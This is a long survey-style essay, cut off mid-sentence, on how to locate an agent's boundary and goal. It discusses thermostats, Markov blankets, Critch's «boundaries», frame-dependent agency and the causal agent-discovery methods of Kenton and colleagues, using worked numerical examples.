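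The regress also shows only that observers can't have drawn every boundary. A biologist whose own boundary doesn't depend on an observer could still draw one around a thermostat. Barandiaran and colleagues would reply that the thermostat is then not an agent in its own right. That may be so, but it concerns what makes something an agent, not whether to investigate the boundary or the goal first.

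We can often detect a goal before finding its bearer. Suppose you rent a house in winter and notice that the living room is always at about 20 degrees. If you open a window, the room cools, but it returns to 20 soon after you close the window, on both mild and freezing days. You have good evidence that something is keeping the room at 20 degrees, although it could be a thermostat, a computer in the cellar or a landlord with a stove. As the argument claims, there has to be a bearer, but you didn't need to know what it was to detect the goal.

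### Finding the entity first

Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, takes agents to be entities that act, perceive and pursue goals, and tries to define these notions for simulated universes in which the same laws hold everywhere. One example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off depending on their neighbours, where some patterns, called gliders, travel across the grid. Biehl argues that we seem to need a sequence of actions and perceptions to reveal a goal, and that we must identify entities to attribute such a sequence to the same thing over time. This is a practical reason to look early for the thing that has the goal.

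If two gliders collide and only one emerges, we can't say whether the first glider reached the far side of the grid until we know whether the survivor is the first, the second or a new one. Methods that pick out patterns separately at each moment don't answer this, because they don't match the patterns at one moment with those at the next. Biehl therefore looks for patterns that extend through time as well as space.

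His criterion is that every part of an entity must make every other part more probable. To test a pattern, one divides it into parts and calculates

log₂ [ p(whole pattern) ÷ ( p(part 1) × p(part 2) × … ) ].

The result is zero if the parts are independent and positive if they occur together more often than independent parts would. One repeats the calculation for every way of dividing the pattern, and the pattern is an entity only if the lowest result is above zero. Suppose two coins are linked so that they always match. Both show heads half the time, whereas two independent coins would do so a quarter of the time, so the ratio is 2, the result is 1, and the pair is an entity. Suppose a third, unconnected coin also shows heads. If we divide the three into the linked pair and the third coin, the whole has a probability of 1/4 and each part has a probability of 1/2. The ratio is then 1 and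 the result is 0, so the three coins together are not an entity.

This procedure finds a boundary without mentioning a goal, as the boundary-first argument recommends. Biehl notes that soap bubbles also pass, and he leaves the definition of goal-directedness to later work. But the test detects coupling of any kind. Rain makes a warped notebook cover more probable, so the rain and the warping would pass as a two-part entity, although they serve no outcome. If the boundary must be settled first, a later test for goals could discard that pair, but it couldn't restore anything that the first stage had wrongly left out.

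### Four choices behind every verdict

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any judgment about whether a system is an agent depends on prior choices. Most of them work at Google DeepMind on reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error to collect rewards. They adapt Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency, splitting the last one in two. An agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt what it does to what happens to it. They argue that applying each condition requires a choice that the condition doesn't determine, and they call the four choices together a reference frame.

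The most familiar choice is where to draw the boundary. We can count a stick as part of the person wielding it or as part of her surroundings. We also have to choose which causes to consider when deciding whether something is the source of its actions. A bird flapping its wings seems to be the source of its movement, whereas a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball isn't the source of its fall. A causal model, a diagram of which variables influence which, can make this distinction precise, but the result depends on which variables the diagram includes. Kenton and colleagues concede this about their own method of finding agents in such models.

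We can attribute too many goals to any system. We could even credit a rock with the goal of rolling downhill. Abel and colleagues cite a mathematical version of this problem. Suppose we try to infer from a program's behaviour which rewards it is trying to collect. One hypothesis is that every outcome has a reward of zero. All behaviour is then equally good, so the hypothesis is consistent with whatever the program does. To exclude it, we have to add a principle that doesn't come from the behaviour, such as a preference for simple explanations.

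Adaptation raises a similar difficulty. A chess program that always plays the same move in the same position adjusts its moves to its opponent's, but it does so by a fixed rule that no experience can change. Before we can say whether the program is adaptive, we have to decide whether a change in its moves is enough or its rule must change too.

*Defining Agency* requires a system to establish its own boundary. Abel and colleagues change this condition, the most important one here, by having an observer first determine which entity to consider. An observer's ability to draw several lines around an organism doesn't show that the dependencies among its processes pick out several individuals, so an enactivist could accept all their examples and reject the conclusion for living things. This reply is limited, however, because Barandiaran and colleagues admit that a modeller often has to choose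 whether to describe something as a change in the conditions of an interaction or as another variable in it. Their account of what makes a system active depends on that distinction, so it also involves a choice of frame.

### When the best policy depends on the boundary

In reinforcement learning, the choice of boundary can change the mathematics. *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) considers programs that learn to play video games from the images on the screen. Programmers usually shrink each image first to save computation. We can treat the shrinking as part of the environment or as part of the agent. With many learning algorithms, the program behaves the same either way, but the choice changes what counts as a state of the environment, and therefore any quantity that depends on the state.

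In Jiang's smallest example, there are two equally likely situations and only one possible action, which earns 1 point in the first situation and none in the second. If the agent's input distinguishes the situations, the action is worth 1 in one and 0 in the other. If the input is an image that has been shrunk until the situations look the same, there is a single situation in which the action is worth 0.5 on average. The same program, which always predicts 0.5, is exactly right under the second description and always wrong under the first. A standard performance guarantee gives a lower bound of 0.5 points under the second description but −0.5 under the first, even though scores can't fall below zero.

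The best course of action can change too. In a simplified form of another of Jiang's examples, a player makes a series of moves, then a coin lands under one of two cups, and the player wins by choosing the cup with the coin. The moves determine the chance that the coin lands under the left cup, which can be anything from 50% to 90%. If the player's input includes the coin's location, the best policy is to choose that cup, which always wins regardless of the earlier moves. If the location stays hidden, the best policy is to use the earlier moves to raise the chance to 90% and then choose the left cup.

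Jiang uses this to show that an expert may be useless as a teacher. A learner who can't see the coin gains nothing by copying the earlier moves of an expert who can, because the expert had no reason to choose them well. (Abel and colleagues credit the dependence of the best policy on the boundary to Jiang's Proposition 10, but that proposition is about whether data can confirm one of the assumptions behind such guarantees. The result about policies comes from elsewhere in the paper.)

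The two examples show slightly different things. Shrinking an image is one event that we can describe in two ways. In the game with cups, moving the boundary changes the information the player can use, so the two best policies belong to players with different abilities. The boundary therefore affects which policy counts as the best available. But Jiang also points out that it doesn't affect the average reward of any *fixed* policy, counted from the start of the game, because anyone can measure that average by playing many games.

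### A thermostat with and without its heater

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* uses a thermostat as its main example and argues that we could draw the thermostat's boundary in several ways. Suppose the thermostat consists of a sensor and a switch that turns on an electric heater when the temperature falls below 20 degrees. The agent, if there is one, could be the thermostat alone or the thermostat and the heater.

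| | Thermostat alone | Thermostat with heater |
|---|---|---|
| What it senses | Air temperature at the sensor | Air temperature at the sensor |
| What it does | Opens and closes a switch | Warms the air |
| Where the heat comes from | The environment | The agent |
| What a failed heater is | An outside disturbance | An internal breakdown |
| What longer heating with a weaker heater is | A response to new surroundings | Compensation between parts |

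In the last row's case, if the room loses heat at a rate of one kilowatt, a two-kilowatt heater has to run half the time to keep it at 20 degrees. If the landlord replaces it with a 1.5-kilowatt heater, the switch will stay closed two-thirds of the time and the room will still be at about 20 degrees. The thermostat has compensated for a change in its surroundings if the heater is outside the boundary, or for a weakness in another part of the same system if the heater is inside.

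Where we draw the boundary also affects whom or what we blame for a failure. Suppose the heater burns out and the room goes cold while the thermostat's switch stays closed. If the system is the thermostat alone, it is still doing everything it can to warm the room, and the cause of the failure lies outside it. If the system includes the heater, it has broken and no longer pursues a warm room in any useful sense.

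Other facts are the same under both boundaries, including the temperature in the room at every moment, when the switch opened and closed, and what would happen if somebody opened a window. We can even learn something about the goal without deciding whether the heater is part of the agent. If you hold a lit candle under the sensor, the heater turns off and the rest of the room gets cold. So the arrangement keeps the *sensor* at 20 degrees, and it keeps the room at 20 only as long as the sensor and the room are at the same temperature.

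Barandiaran and colleagues would say that neither boundary encloses an agent. A thermostat doesn't build or repair itself, and they hold that a system that only satisfies norms imposed from outside is not a model of agency. On their view, the two descriptions don't compete, because there is no agent whose boundary they could disagree about.

### From frame-dependent to arbitrary

Abel and colleagues call the choices that make up a frame arbitrary. This could mean that the definition of agency doesn't settle these choices or, more strongly, that we have no reason to make them one way rather than another. Their examples support the weaker claim. They also ask which principles for selecting a frame are defensible, and suggest that we might prefer frames that help us predict or explain. There would be little point in looking for such principles if the stronger claim were true.

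The term "reference frame" comes from physics, where dependence on a frame doesn't make anything arbitrary in the stronger sense. A passenger sitting on a train has a speed of zero relative to the train and perhaps 100 kilometres per hour relative to the track. Each figure is correct in its own frame, either can be converted into the other, and whether she arrives on time doesn't depend on the frame. Abel and colleagues leave a mathematical definition of their frames to future work, so nobody can yet say in general which facts about agents would stay the same when the frame changes. At least some would, since the temperature of the room and the average reward of a fixed policy don't depend on where the boundary is drawn.

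We can also reject some frames because they make bad predictions. If a rock had the goal of reaching the bottom of a hill, we would expect it to get around a low wall at least sometimes, but it stops there. The hypothesis that every outcome is worth zero can never turn out wrong, but it doesn't help us predict what the program will do next. Preferring informative hypotheses is a further commitment, as Abel and colleagues would say, but we make the same commitment whenever we choose between theories, and we don't usually conclude that the theories are arbitrary.

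Two frames sometimes give different answers because they concern different systems. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, define an agent as a system that organises information from its surroundings into a model and uses that model in later interactions. They accept that this makes agency a matter of perspective. An atom might qualify if we treat it as a structure made of particles, but not if we treat it as a single thing without parts. An ant is an agent, and on a larger scale so is the anthill. Barzegar and colleagues rightly see no contradiction in this, since an ant and an anthill are two systems and both could be agents.

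Abel and colleagues note that choosing a different boundary seems to change which agent we are asking about, whereas choosing a different standard of adaptation changes the answer about the same agent. They reply that their argument doesn't depend on boundaries alone, since the other three conditions also need a frame. But for anyone asking where an agent ends, this difference removes many of the apparent conflicts. A real conflict arises when two boundaries are proposed for the system pursuing a single goal, as with Otto. If both do equally well on every test we can think of, the choice between them may be arbitrary even in the stronger sense. That would be a discovery about Otto, and wouldn't follow just because the question needs a frame.

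### Starting from the goal

The opposite approach is to specify an outcome and then ask what produces it. The simplest way to do this doesn't divide the world into agent and environment. For example, a whole room, including its air, walls, thermostat and heater, ends up at about 20 degrees whether it starts at 12 or 17, and it returns there after somebody opens a window. The room therefore has the plasticity and persistence that Nagel's tradition looks for. But so does a marble together with its bowl, and we still don't know which parts of the room matter to the outcome.

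tsvibt, in *Telopheme, telophore, and telotect*, an essay about how minds come to have lasting effects on the world, proposes a way to find the parts that matter. The essay uses the word "telopheme" for whatever element specifies a mind's ultimate effects. An example is a utility function, a rule that scores possible worlds by how good they are. Writing down a utility function achieves nothing unless something turns it into action. The "telophore", from the Greek for "goal-bearer", is the smallest set of elements that is enough to make the telopheme govern what happens.

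A machine might have a utility function, a model of the world and a procedure for choosing actions. The telophore must include more than the procedure, because without a model of the world the procedure couldn't work out which actions would lead to the best result. But the telophore needn't include everything the machine knows. If we can see that the machine revises its beliefs correctly in response to evidence, we can be confident that it will learn what it needs to about its surroundings, and we can ignore the details of what it has learned.

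The set can also extend beyond the machine. Suppose a human supervisor can change anything in the machine, including its goal. If the goal continues to govern what the machine does, that is partly because the supervisor examined it and left it unchanged. This part of the explanation lies outside the machine, so tsvibt concludes that the telophore includes both the machine and the human. If we had set the boundary at the machine's casing before asking about its goal, we would have missed the supervisor's role.

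The same reasoning applies to the rented house. The thermostat's dial stays at 20 all winter only if whoever lives there leaves it alone, so an explanation of a whole winter at 20 degrees has to include that person, while an explanation of one night at 20 degrees, when everyone was asleep, does not. The boundary depends on how long the outcome has to last. In the dispute over whether a thermostat's goal really belongs to its user, both sides could therefore be right about different periods.

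One might object that letting a goal stand isn't the same as pursuing it. A burglar who could have smashed the thermostat but didn't has also let the room stay at 20 degrees, yet he isn't part of anything that keeps it warm. The supervisor seems to differ from the burglar by responding to what the machine does. The supervisor would change the machine's goal if it began to cause harm, whereas the burglar doesn't care about the temperature. So being able to interfere isn't enough. The person's decision whether to interfere must also depend on how the system behaves, which tsvibt's definition doesn't directly require.

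A harder problem is that there may be more than one smallest set. In the cockpit that Hutchins describes, one of the two marked dials would be enough to keep the plane at safe speeds on a normal flight, so there are two smallest sets, each missing one dial. But the crew needs both dials to catch a misread card. Either set therefore leaves out a dial that helps make the cockpit reliable.

Both dials belong to the set again if we specify the outcome more fully, as safe speeds *even if one pilot misreads the card*. So we have to specify both the outcome and the disturbances it should survive. The more disturbances we include, the larger the set becomes. If we include engine failure, it will contain the second engine, and if we include the loss of all the instruments, it may contain an air traffic controller.

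To stop the set from growing, the essay usefully distinguishes the telophore from the "telotect", which is whatever brought the goal and its bearer into existence. A machine might use one method of making decisions to design a better one and then switch to it. The old method helped to create the telophore but isn't part of it, since the machine would now behave the same if it had acquired the new method another way. Likewise, the people who wrote the airline's manual shaped what the crew does, but the crew could land today's flight even if every one of those writers had retired. tsvibt admits that such lines are often blurred and that we lack the concepts to draw a tight boundary around a telophore.

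Starting from the goal doesn't avoid the boundary completely either. The essay begins by supposing a mind with large effects, and only later extends the telophore to the human supervisor. This approach also needs a stated goal to work from. tsvibt thinks humans have no telopheme, at least so far, and an ant colony presumably has none that we could read.

### Revising both together

Since each approach borrows from the other, one could start with a guess about the boundary and a guess about the goal, and use each to correct the other. A careless version of this would be circular. If we draw an agent's boundary around whatever serves its goal, and define its goal as whatever the things inside that boundary bring about, then any collection of objects counts as an agent whose goal is whatever it happens to do. A rock and a hillside, for example, would form an agent whose goal is for the rock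 to reach the bottom.

But we can sometimes determine two unknowns together without circularity. If x + y = 10 and x − y = 2, then x is 6 and y is 4, and we didn't need to know either number first. This works because the two equations are independent. With only the first equation, we could pick any x and find a y to match, which is the problem with the rock and the hillside. A boundary and a goal can correct each other if the evidence restricts them separately.

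In the rented house, you can find the goal and the boundary by revising each in turn. You first guess that something keeps the room at 20 degrees, then open the window to test this and see what changes. The switch closes and the heater comes on, but the sofa doesn't change, so your first boundary includes the switch and the heater and leaves out the sofa. Next you disturb something inside that boundary by holding a candle under the sensor. The room gets cold, so you revise the goal from "room at 20 degrees" to "sensor at 20 degrees".

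The new goal can then change the boundary. Suppose someone who dislikes the heater's noise moves a candle toward the sensor when it cools and away when it gets too warm. She makes the room cold, so under the first goal she is an outside disturbance. But under the revised goal she contributes to the outcome, and a boundary based on contribution would have to include her. If that seems absurd, it is a reason to doubt that "sensor at 20 degrees" fully describes what the heating is for, and perhaps to consider the person who installed it.

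At each step, the result could have contradicted the guess. The room might not have warmed up again, or the candle might have made no difference. How the room responds when you open the window doesn't depend on where you think the agent ends, so the evidence doesn't just restate the original assumption. Abel and colleagues could answer that you still chose to measure temperature. Any test of this kind does require choosing what to measure, but that choice can be corrected too. If you had treated the room's temperature as a single number, you couldn't have made sense of the candle's effect until you measured the temperature at the sensor separately.

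Barandiaran and colleagues describe something similar as an ideal. They suggest that a perfect definition would apply to a model with unlabelled variables and determine almost automatically which variables make up the system, which norms it must satisfy and whether it is an agent. They don't claim to have reached this ideal. The questions they leave open include whether features of the environment that repeatedly depend on an agent should count as part of that agent, and what to say about tools.

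A beaver's dam decays unless beavers repair it, and the beavers rely on the deep water behind it to keep predators away. If mutual dependence makes processes part of one individual, the dam is plausibly part of a system that includes the beavers, but if the individual is the beaver's body, the dam is something it built. Watching the beavers mend a leak supports both descriptions, because in both the repair keeps the water deep and the beavers safe.

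## Boundaries found by statistical independence and by response to consequences

Some researchers have tried to find an agent's boundary by running tests on data, which might settle cases like the beavers' dam without anyone deciding in advance how to classify the dam. Some tests look for variables that statistically separate an inside from an outside. Others change the consequences of a system's actions and check whether the system then acts differently.

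### What a Markov blanket is

Variables that separate an inside from an outside form a Markov blanket, a term that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988. A set of variables is a blanket between the two if

I(inside; outside | blanket) = 0.

Here *I* stands for mutual information, the average number of bits we learn about one thing by observing another, and the vertical bar means "when we already know".

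Suppose an outdoor sensor controls the switch of a greenhouse heater. Of 1,000 nights, 500 are frosty. The sensor reads the weather correctly on 90% of nights, and the switch responds correctly to the reading on 90% of nights, whatever the weather.

| | Frosty nights | Mild nights |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor reads "frost" | 450 | 50 |
| Sensor reads "frost" and the switch closes | 405 | 45 |
| Sensor reads "mild" | 50 | 450 |
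| Sensor reads "mild" and the switch closes | 5 | 45 |

The switch closes on 410 of the frosty nights but only 90 of the mild ones, so knowing the weather gives us about 0.32 bits of information about the switch on average. But when the sensor reads "frost", the switch closes 90% of the time whether the night is frosty (405 out of 450) or mild (45 out of 50). When it reads "mild", the switch closes 10% of the time in both kinds of weather. Once we know the reading, knowing the weather doesn't help us predict the switch any better, so the sensor is a blanket between the weather and the switch.

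The causes in this example form a chain, but blankets are less intuitive when two causes share an effect. Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket*, explains that a variable's blanket contains its direct causes, its direct effects, and any other direct causes of those effects. Suppose the greenhouse is warm by day if the heater is on or the sun is shining, and each happens on half of all days, independently of the other. If we know only that the greenhouse is warm, the chance that the heater is on is two in three. If we also learn that the sun isn't shining, the heater must be on. The heater's blanket therefore has to include the sunshine, so a Markov blanket needn't be a physical surface around the thing it belongs to.

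Even a blanket that coincides with a surface may not enclose an agent. Heat reaches the middle of a rock only through its outer layer. If we know the middle's starting temperature and the outer layer's temperature at every moment since, we can learn nothing more about the middle's current temperature from the weather. The outer layer is therefore a blanket, although the rock has no goals.

Requiring the blanket to last wouldn't exclude the rock. Clark quotes the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who holds that a cell's surface may be a Markov blanket but a candle flame can't have one, because moving gas destroys any pattern at its surface almost at once. That may distinguish cells from flames, but rocks last longer than cells. The equation also holds just as well if we swap "inside" and "outside", so it doesn't determine whether the agent is the rock or everything except the rock.

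### Giving the blanket a direction

Andrew Critch, who works on AI safety, tries to remove this symmetry in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022). He divides the world into four parts. The viscera (V) are the inside of a living system, and the environment (E) is everything outside it. The other two form the boundary between them. The viscera mainly control the active boundary (A), which carries the system's actions, and the environment mainly controls the passive boundary (P), which carries the system's perceptions. In a person, the viscera would include the brain, the active boundary the muscles, and the passive boundary the eyes and ears.

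Critch then measures how much information gets past the boundary from one moment to the next. If we mark the later moment with a dash, his two measures are

infiltration = I(V′, A′; E | V, A, P)

exfiltration = I(P′, E′; V | A, P, E).

Infiltration is how much the environment helps predict the system's next inner state and action, beyond what the system and its perceptions already predict. If a blow to the head changes what a person does next, the environment has affected her brain without going through her eyes or ears. Exfiltration is how much the inner state helps predict the next perceptions and surroundings, beyond what her actions and present surroundings already predict. A scanner that reads her brain activity picks up information that didn't pass through her muscles. Critch combines the values from all moments, for instance by taking their average or maximum. Infiltration and exfiltration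 are both zero for a perfect boundary, but he expects real boundaries to be only approximate.

This lets him define a decision rule as any function that takes the viscera and the boundary at one moment and gives probabilities for the viscera and the active boundary at the next. Such a rule doesn't take the environment as an input, so it can describe the system perfectly only if infiltration is zero. Finally, Critch requires the system's decisions to keep the whole arrangement going, including the boundary and the accuracy of the rule. He doesn't require the decisions to be good, so an animal that chooses badly but predictably, and survives, meets the definition.

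A system can also open its boundary without losing it. When two single-celled paramecia exchange DNA, a great deal enters each from outside. Critch doesn't count this as a violation of either boundary if each cell opens because its own decision rule led it to, and the rule still works afterwards.

It isn't clear that all this excludes the rock. Its outer layer passes heat inwards and outwards, the laws of physics give an accurate rule for what its inside does next, and the arrangement may last for millions of years. Critch accepts any function of the right form as a decision rule, so the rock doesn't have to decide anything in the ordinary sense. He avoids calling his systems agents because he thinks living systems are often not very agentic. His definition may suit its purpose, which is to say what it means to respect a living system's boundary, without identifying which bounded things pursue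 goals.

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in agent foundations, objected in the comments to dividing the boundary into two. He expects some features of a real boundary to seem controlled by both sides or by neither. A hand that feels an object by squeezing it is a plausible example, since the squeeze is both an action and a way of perceiving. Critch proposed measuring each side's control over a feature with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors, and assigning the feature to the side with more control. This makes the division definite, but Garrabrant doubted that the resulting categories would be natural.

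### Agents that move

*Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (Abram Demski, 2023) presents an argument by Sam Eisenstat that no version of this approach could work. For example, an animal in a field might walk to whichever of two squares has food. Our model of the field has one variable for what the left square contains at noon and another for the right square. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of such variables. If we draw it around the left square at noon, it encloses the animal on some days and only grass on others. If we leave that square out, we miss the animal whenever it goes left.

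A blanket is defined by how variables depend on one another across everything that might happen, so we can't find one by looking at where the animal is on a particular day and drawing the blanket around that square. If we already knew the value of every variable, any set of variables would trivially be a blanket, because there would be nothing left to learn. We could instead use a model with a single variable for the animal at noon, wherever it is. But to build that model we must already have identified the animal, which is what we wanted to use the blanket for.

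John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that a blanket can be any quantity calculated from the model's original variables, and needn't be a set of those variables. It could be the temperature of the animal's skin, for example, wherever the skin is. Demski accepted this and marked his post as no longer endorsed, explaining that his argument had needlessly assumed that a blanket must fit neatly into a causal model of the world.

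This refuted the claim that blankets can't mark the boundary of a moving agent, but it didn't show how to find a blanket that does. Wentworth himself pointed out that if we know which quantity is the blanket, we presumably already know where the agent is. Demski disagreed, because we can know that skin temperature and the light falling on the skin together form a blanket without knowing where the skin is. Both points seem right. We don't need the animal's location to define "the temperature of its skin", but we need some way to recognise the animal.

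A search through all quantities wouldn't supply one, because some satisfy the equation trivially. For example, a quantity that records the entire state of the outside is a blanket, because once we know it, we can't learn more by observing the outside. We could ask for the smallest blanket, which Pearl calls a Markov boundary, but we would first have to choose the inside it surrounds.

Another problem is that Critch needs to know which parts of a boundary carry perceptions in and which carry actions out. In a causal model of fixed variables, the arrows show this. Demski noted that it is hard to recover these directions if the blanket is an arbitrary quantity unrelated to the causal model. Eisenstat was only partly satisfied by Wentworth's reply for a similar reason. One reader suggested that Critch's definitions already allow the boundary to depend on the state of the world. Demski answered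 that conditional independence would then need a definition for a shifting boundary, and he suspected that this would lead back to Wentworth's proposal. In the notes published as *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, he says that he knows of no other framework that works, but sees no fundamental reason why one couldn't exist.

### Blankets in the model and blankets in the world

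Philosophers have argued about Markov blankets mostly because of Friston's free energy principle. It holds that anything that maintains itself must act as if to avoid sensory states that are improbable under its model of the world. Friston and his followers place a Markov blanket between such a system and its surroundings, and have used the idea to locate the limits of minds and living things. One group has applied it to the Earth's climate.

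Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues object in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* that treating a Markov blanket as a system's real boundary mistakes a feature of a model for a feature of the world. A statistician who finds a blanket in a diagram of variables can use it to identify which variables she can ignore when predicting another. They call this a "Pearl blanket" and compare it to something on a map. A "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary in the territory, where a system meets its environment. They argue that the mathematics supports only Pearl blankets. Claiming that a Friston blanket exists requires further assumptions about the world, and those assumptions, rather than the mathematics, then justify the conclusions.

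The greenhouse illustrates their point. The sunshine belonged to the heater's blanket because our model included the temperature. If we delete the temperature from the model, the sunshine and the heater are independent and the sunshine is no longer part of the blanket, although nothing has changed in the greenhouse. A boundary between two physical things shouldn't depend on which variables we include in a model.

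This doesn't prove that all blankets are mere tools. Sánchez-Cañizares (2022), in *Markov blankets as boundary conditions*, replies that Bruineberg and colleagues underestimate how far blankets can be the actual boundaries of systems. Heat does have to pass through the rock's outer layer, and any accurate, sufficiently detailed model will reflect this. But then our reason to believe in the boundary comes from the physics of heat, roughly as Bruineberg and colleagues say it must.

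Clark accepts Friston's framework but reaches a related conclusion. He is answering the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, who argues that the mind has one blanket, which starts at the sensory receptors and ends mainly in the spinal cord. On Hohwy's view, notebooks and smartphones lie outside the mind. Clark replies that living things have many nested blankets, from those of a cell's parts up to those of whole organisms and beyond. Microbes in and on the human body have their own, for instance. He thinks that no blanket is privileged in itself, and that we emphasise different ones depending on what we are trying to explain.

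Blankets also change over time. No single blanket lasts through an insect's whole life as it turns from a caterpillar into a butterfly, yet Clark thinks the caterpillar survives the change. He identifies the insect with the process that builds one form after another. Similarly, a blind person's cane marks the limit of her senses while she uses it, but becomes another object in the room when she loses it.

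Clark's reply is effective against Hohwy, but it makes blankets less useful for finding an agent. He discusses an experiment in which Botox injections stiffened people's faces and slowed their reading of emotional sentences. The face might have been part of the process of understanding the sentences, or it might only have provided input to it. Clark observes that asking whether the face lies inside the mind's blanket doesn't settle this, because there are blankets on both sides of the face and we would have to know which one is the mind's.

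### Changing what actions lead to

The rock satisfied the blanket equation because that equation concerns only how variables depend on one another, not what any of them is *for*. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) test for purpose directly in *Discovering Agents*, which proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water as well as any plug could, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

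Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it intended only 75% of the time and otherwise slides the opposite way. One of the outer squares contains cheese, and 90% of the time it is the right-hand one. If the mouse heads right, it gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it heads left, the probability is 0.3. We can change either the ice or the cheese and work out what the mouse should do.

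| Chance of going where it intends | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Chance of cheese if it heads right | Chance of cheese if it heads left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 90% | 70% | 30% |
| 75% | 10% | 30% | 70% |
| 25% | 90% | 30% | 70% |

A mouse that wants cheese and has time to learn about each change will head right in the first case and left in the other two.

Kenton and colleagues represent this with a *mechanised causal graph*. It starts as an ordinary causal diagram, with an arrow from the mouse's choice to its position and another from its position to whether it gets the cheese. They then pair each of these three variables with a second one, its mechanism, which specifies how the variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the position is how slippery the ice is, for the cheese variable it is how likely the cheese is to be on each side, and for the choice it is the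 mouse's rule for choosing.

Arrows can also run between mechanisms. Making the ice more slippery or moving the cheese changes the mouse's rule, which is the mechanism behind its choice, so there are arrows from the ice and the cheese to the rule. These arrows run in the opposite direction to those in the ordinary diagram, where the choice affects the position and the cheese, since the mouse behaves as it does because of what its behaviour leads to.

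The test for agency relies on lasting changes to a mechanism. If the experimenter makes the ice more slippery and leaves it that way for many trials, the mouse can adjust its rule. Pushing the mouse to the left in one trial without warning changes its position but gives it no opportunity to learn.

### Finding the decision and the goal

The detection procedure first finds the arrows in the graph. It fixes every variable except two, changes one of those two, and checks whether the other responds. If it does, there is an arrow from the changed variable to the other. The procedure repeats this for every pair of variables, including mechanisms.

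This shows that the mouse's rule depends on both the ice and the cheese, but not which of them the mouse cares about for its own sake. To find out, the experimenter makes the cheese independent of the mouse's position, for instance by tossing a coin to decide whether to feed the mouse. The mouse then has no reason to care about the ice, and its rule stops responding to changes in the ice. So the mouse cared about its position only as a way of getting cheese. Nothing in the diagram comes after the cheese, so the rule's response to the cheese can't depend on a further effect.

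The procedure must also check that the rule responds because of the choice's consequences. The experimenter now puts the mouse in a random square whatever it chooses. The mouse gets the cheese half the time either way, so moving the cheese no longer gives it a reason to change its rule. If the rule still changed, something other than the consequences of the choice would be responsible. Kenton and colleagues call an arrow between mechanisms terminal if it passes both checks, persisting when we cut off everything downstream of the supposed goal and disappearing when we cut off the effects of the supposed decision.

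A second procedure uses the terminal arrows to label the original variables. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points into its mechanism, and a utility, something an agent wants for its own sake, if one points out of its mechanism. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. Here, the choice is a decision, the cheese is a utility, the position is a chance variable, and there is one agent.

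Kenton and colleagues prove that the two procedures together label everything correctly under five assumptions, some of them demanding. Every agent must always choose its best available option and break ties the same way every time. Otherwise the mouse might change its rule for no reason when the experimenter places it at random, and the procedure would give the wrong result. The experimenter must also be able to change every mechanism at will, which is easy in a simulated grid but hard with most animals.

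By this definition, a thermostat is not an agent, because it doesn't adapt. If somebody altered the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold. But the thermostat's designers would have wired it differently if they had known about such a heater, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Likewise, a program that learns by trial and error is an agent during training, but usually not once training has ended and its rule is fixed. An individual bacterium would presumably keep swimming towards sugar for some time after sugar had become poisonous, in which case the agent would have to include the natural selection that shaped it.

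This draws the boundary very differently from tsvibt's essay, which leaves out whatever merely brought a goal and its bearer into existence. tsvibt asks what keeps a goal in force now, whereas Kenton and colleagues ask what fitted the behaviour to its consequences, which for a thermostat was its designers. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

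### How the answer depends on the variables

Kenton and colleagues use a thermometer to show how much the choice of variables in a model affects which of them count as the decision and the goal. A designer draws a blueprint, a factory builds the thermometer from it, and the thermometer's readings are correct or incorrect. If the model includes all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. If it omits the blueprint, the thermometer is the decision, because a change in the temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. If it includes the blueprint but omits the readings, the thermometer is the goal. Kenton and colleagues find all three descriptions reasonable, since each captures part of what the designer was doing.

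The number of agents can also depend on how detailed the model is. In a common design for learning programs, a component called the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and another called the actor picks the action that the critic rates highest. If a model includes the critic's predictions, the procedure finds two agents. The actor's goal is a high rating from the critic and the critic's goal is an accurate prediction, so neither has the reward itself as its goal. A coarser model that omits those predictions has a single agent, which tries to influence the reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both models as accurate, so this seems to be a case in which a whole has a goal that its parts lack. It also shows that we can miss the whole by describing the parts in more detail.

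The procedure can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose a robot wants whatever a person wants, but has to work out what that is by watching her. All their decisions serve one utility, so the procedure assigns them to one agent. Kenton and colleagues count this as an error, because the situation breaks their assumption that separate agents reason about their decisions independently. They hope to correct it, perhaps by taking account of what each can know or remember. But it may not be an error in every such case, since two things that adjust to each other for the sake of one outcome are at least candidates for being a single agent.

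*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticises the method because its result depends on how we draw the diagram. We can draw the mechanisms as separate variables or leave them implicit in an ordinary causal model. According to the critics, the two versions of the mouse example describe essentially the same situation, but the procedure finds an agent only in the version with explicit mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues could reply that an ordinary diagram contains less information, because it leaves out how the mouse would respond to lasting changes. The critics instead propose a graded score that measures how well we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given goal.

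### Weighing a goal against a reflex

An earlier proposal also relies on prediction but needs no experiments. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn Dennett's idea into a calculation. We can explain a system's behaviour as that of a device, which follows a rule connecting inputs to outputs, or as that of an agent, which does whatever best serves some goal. They give the two explanations equal probability at the start and then apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence:

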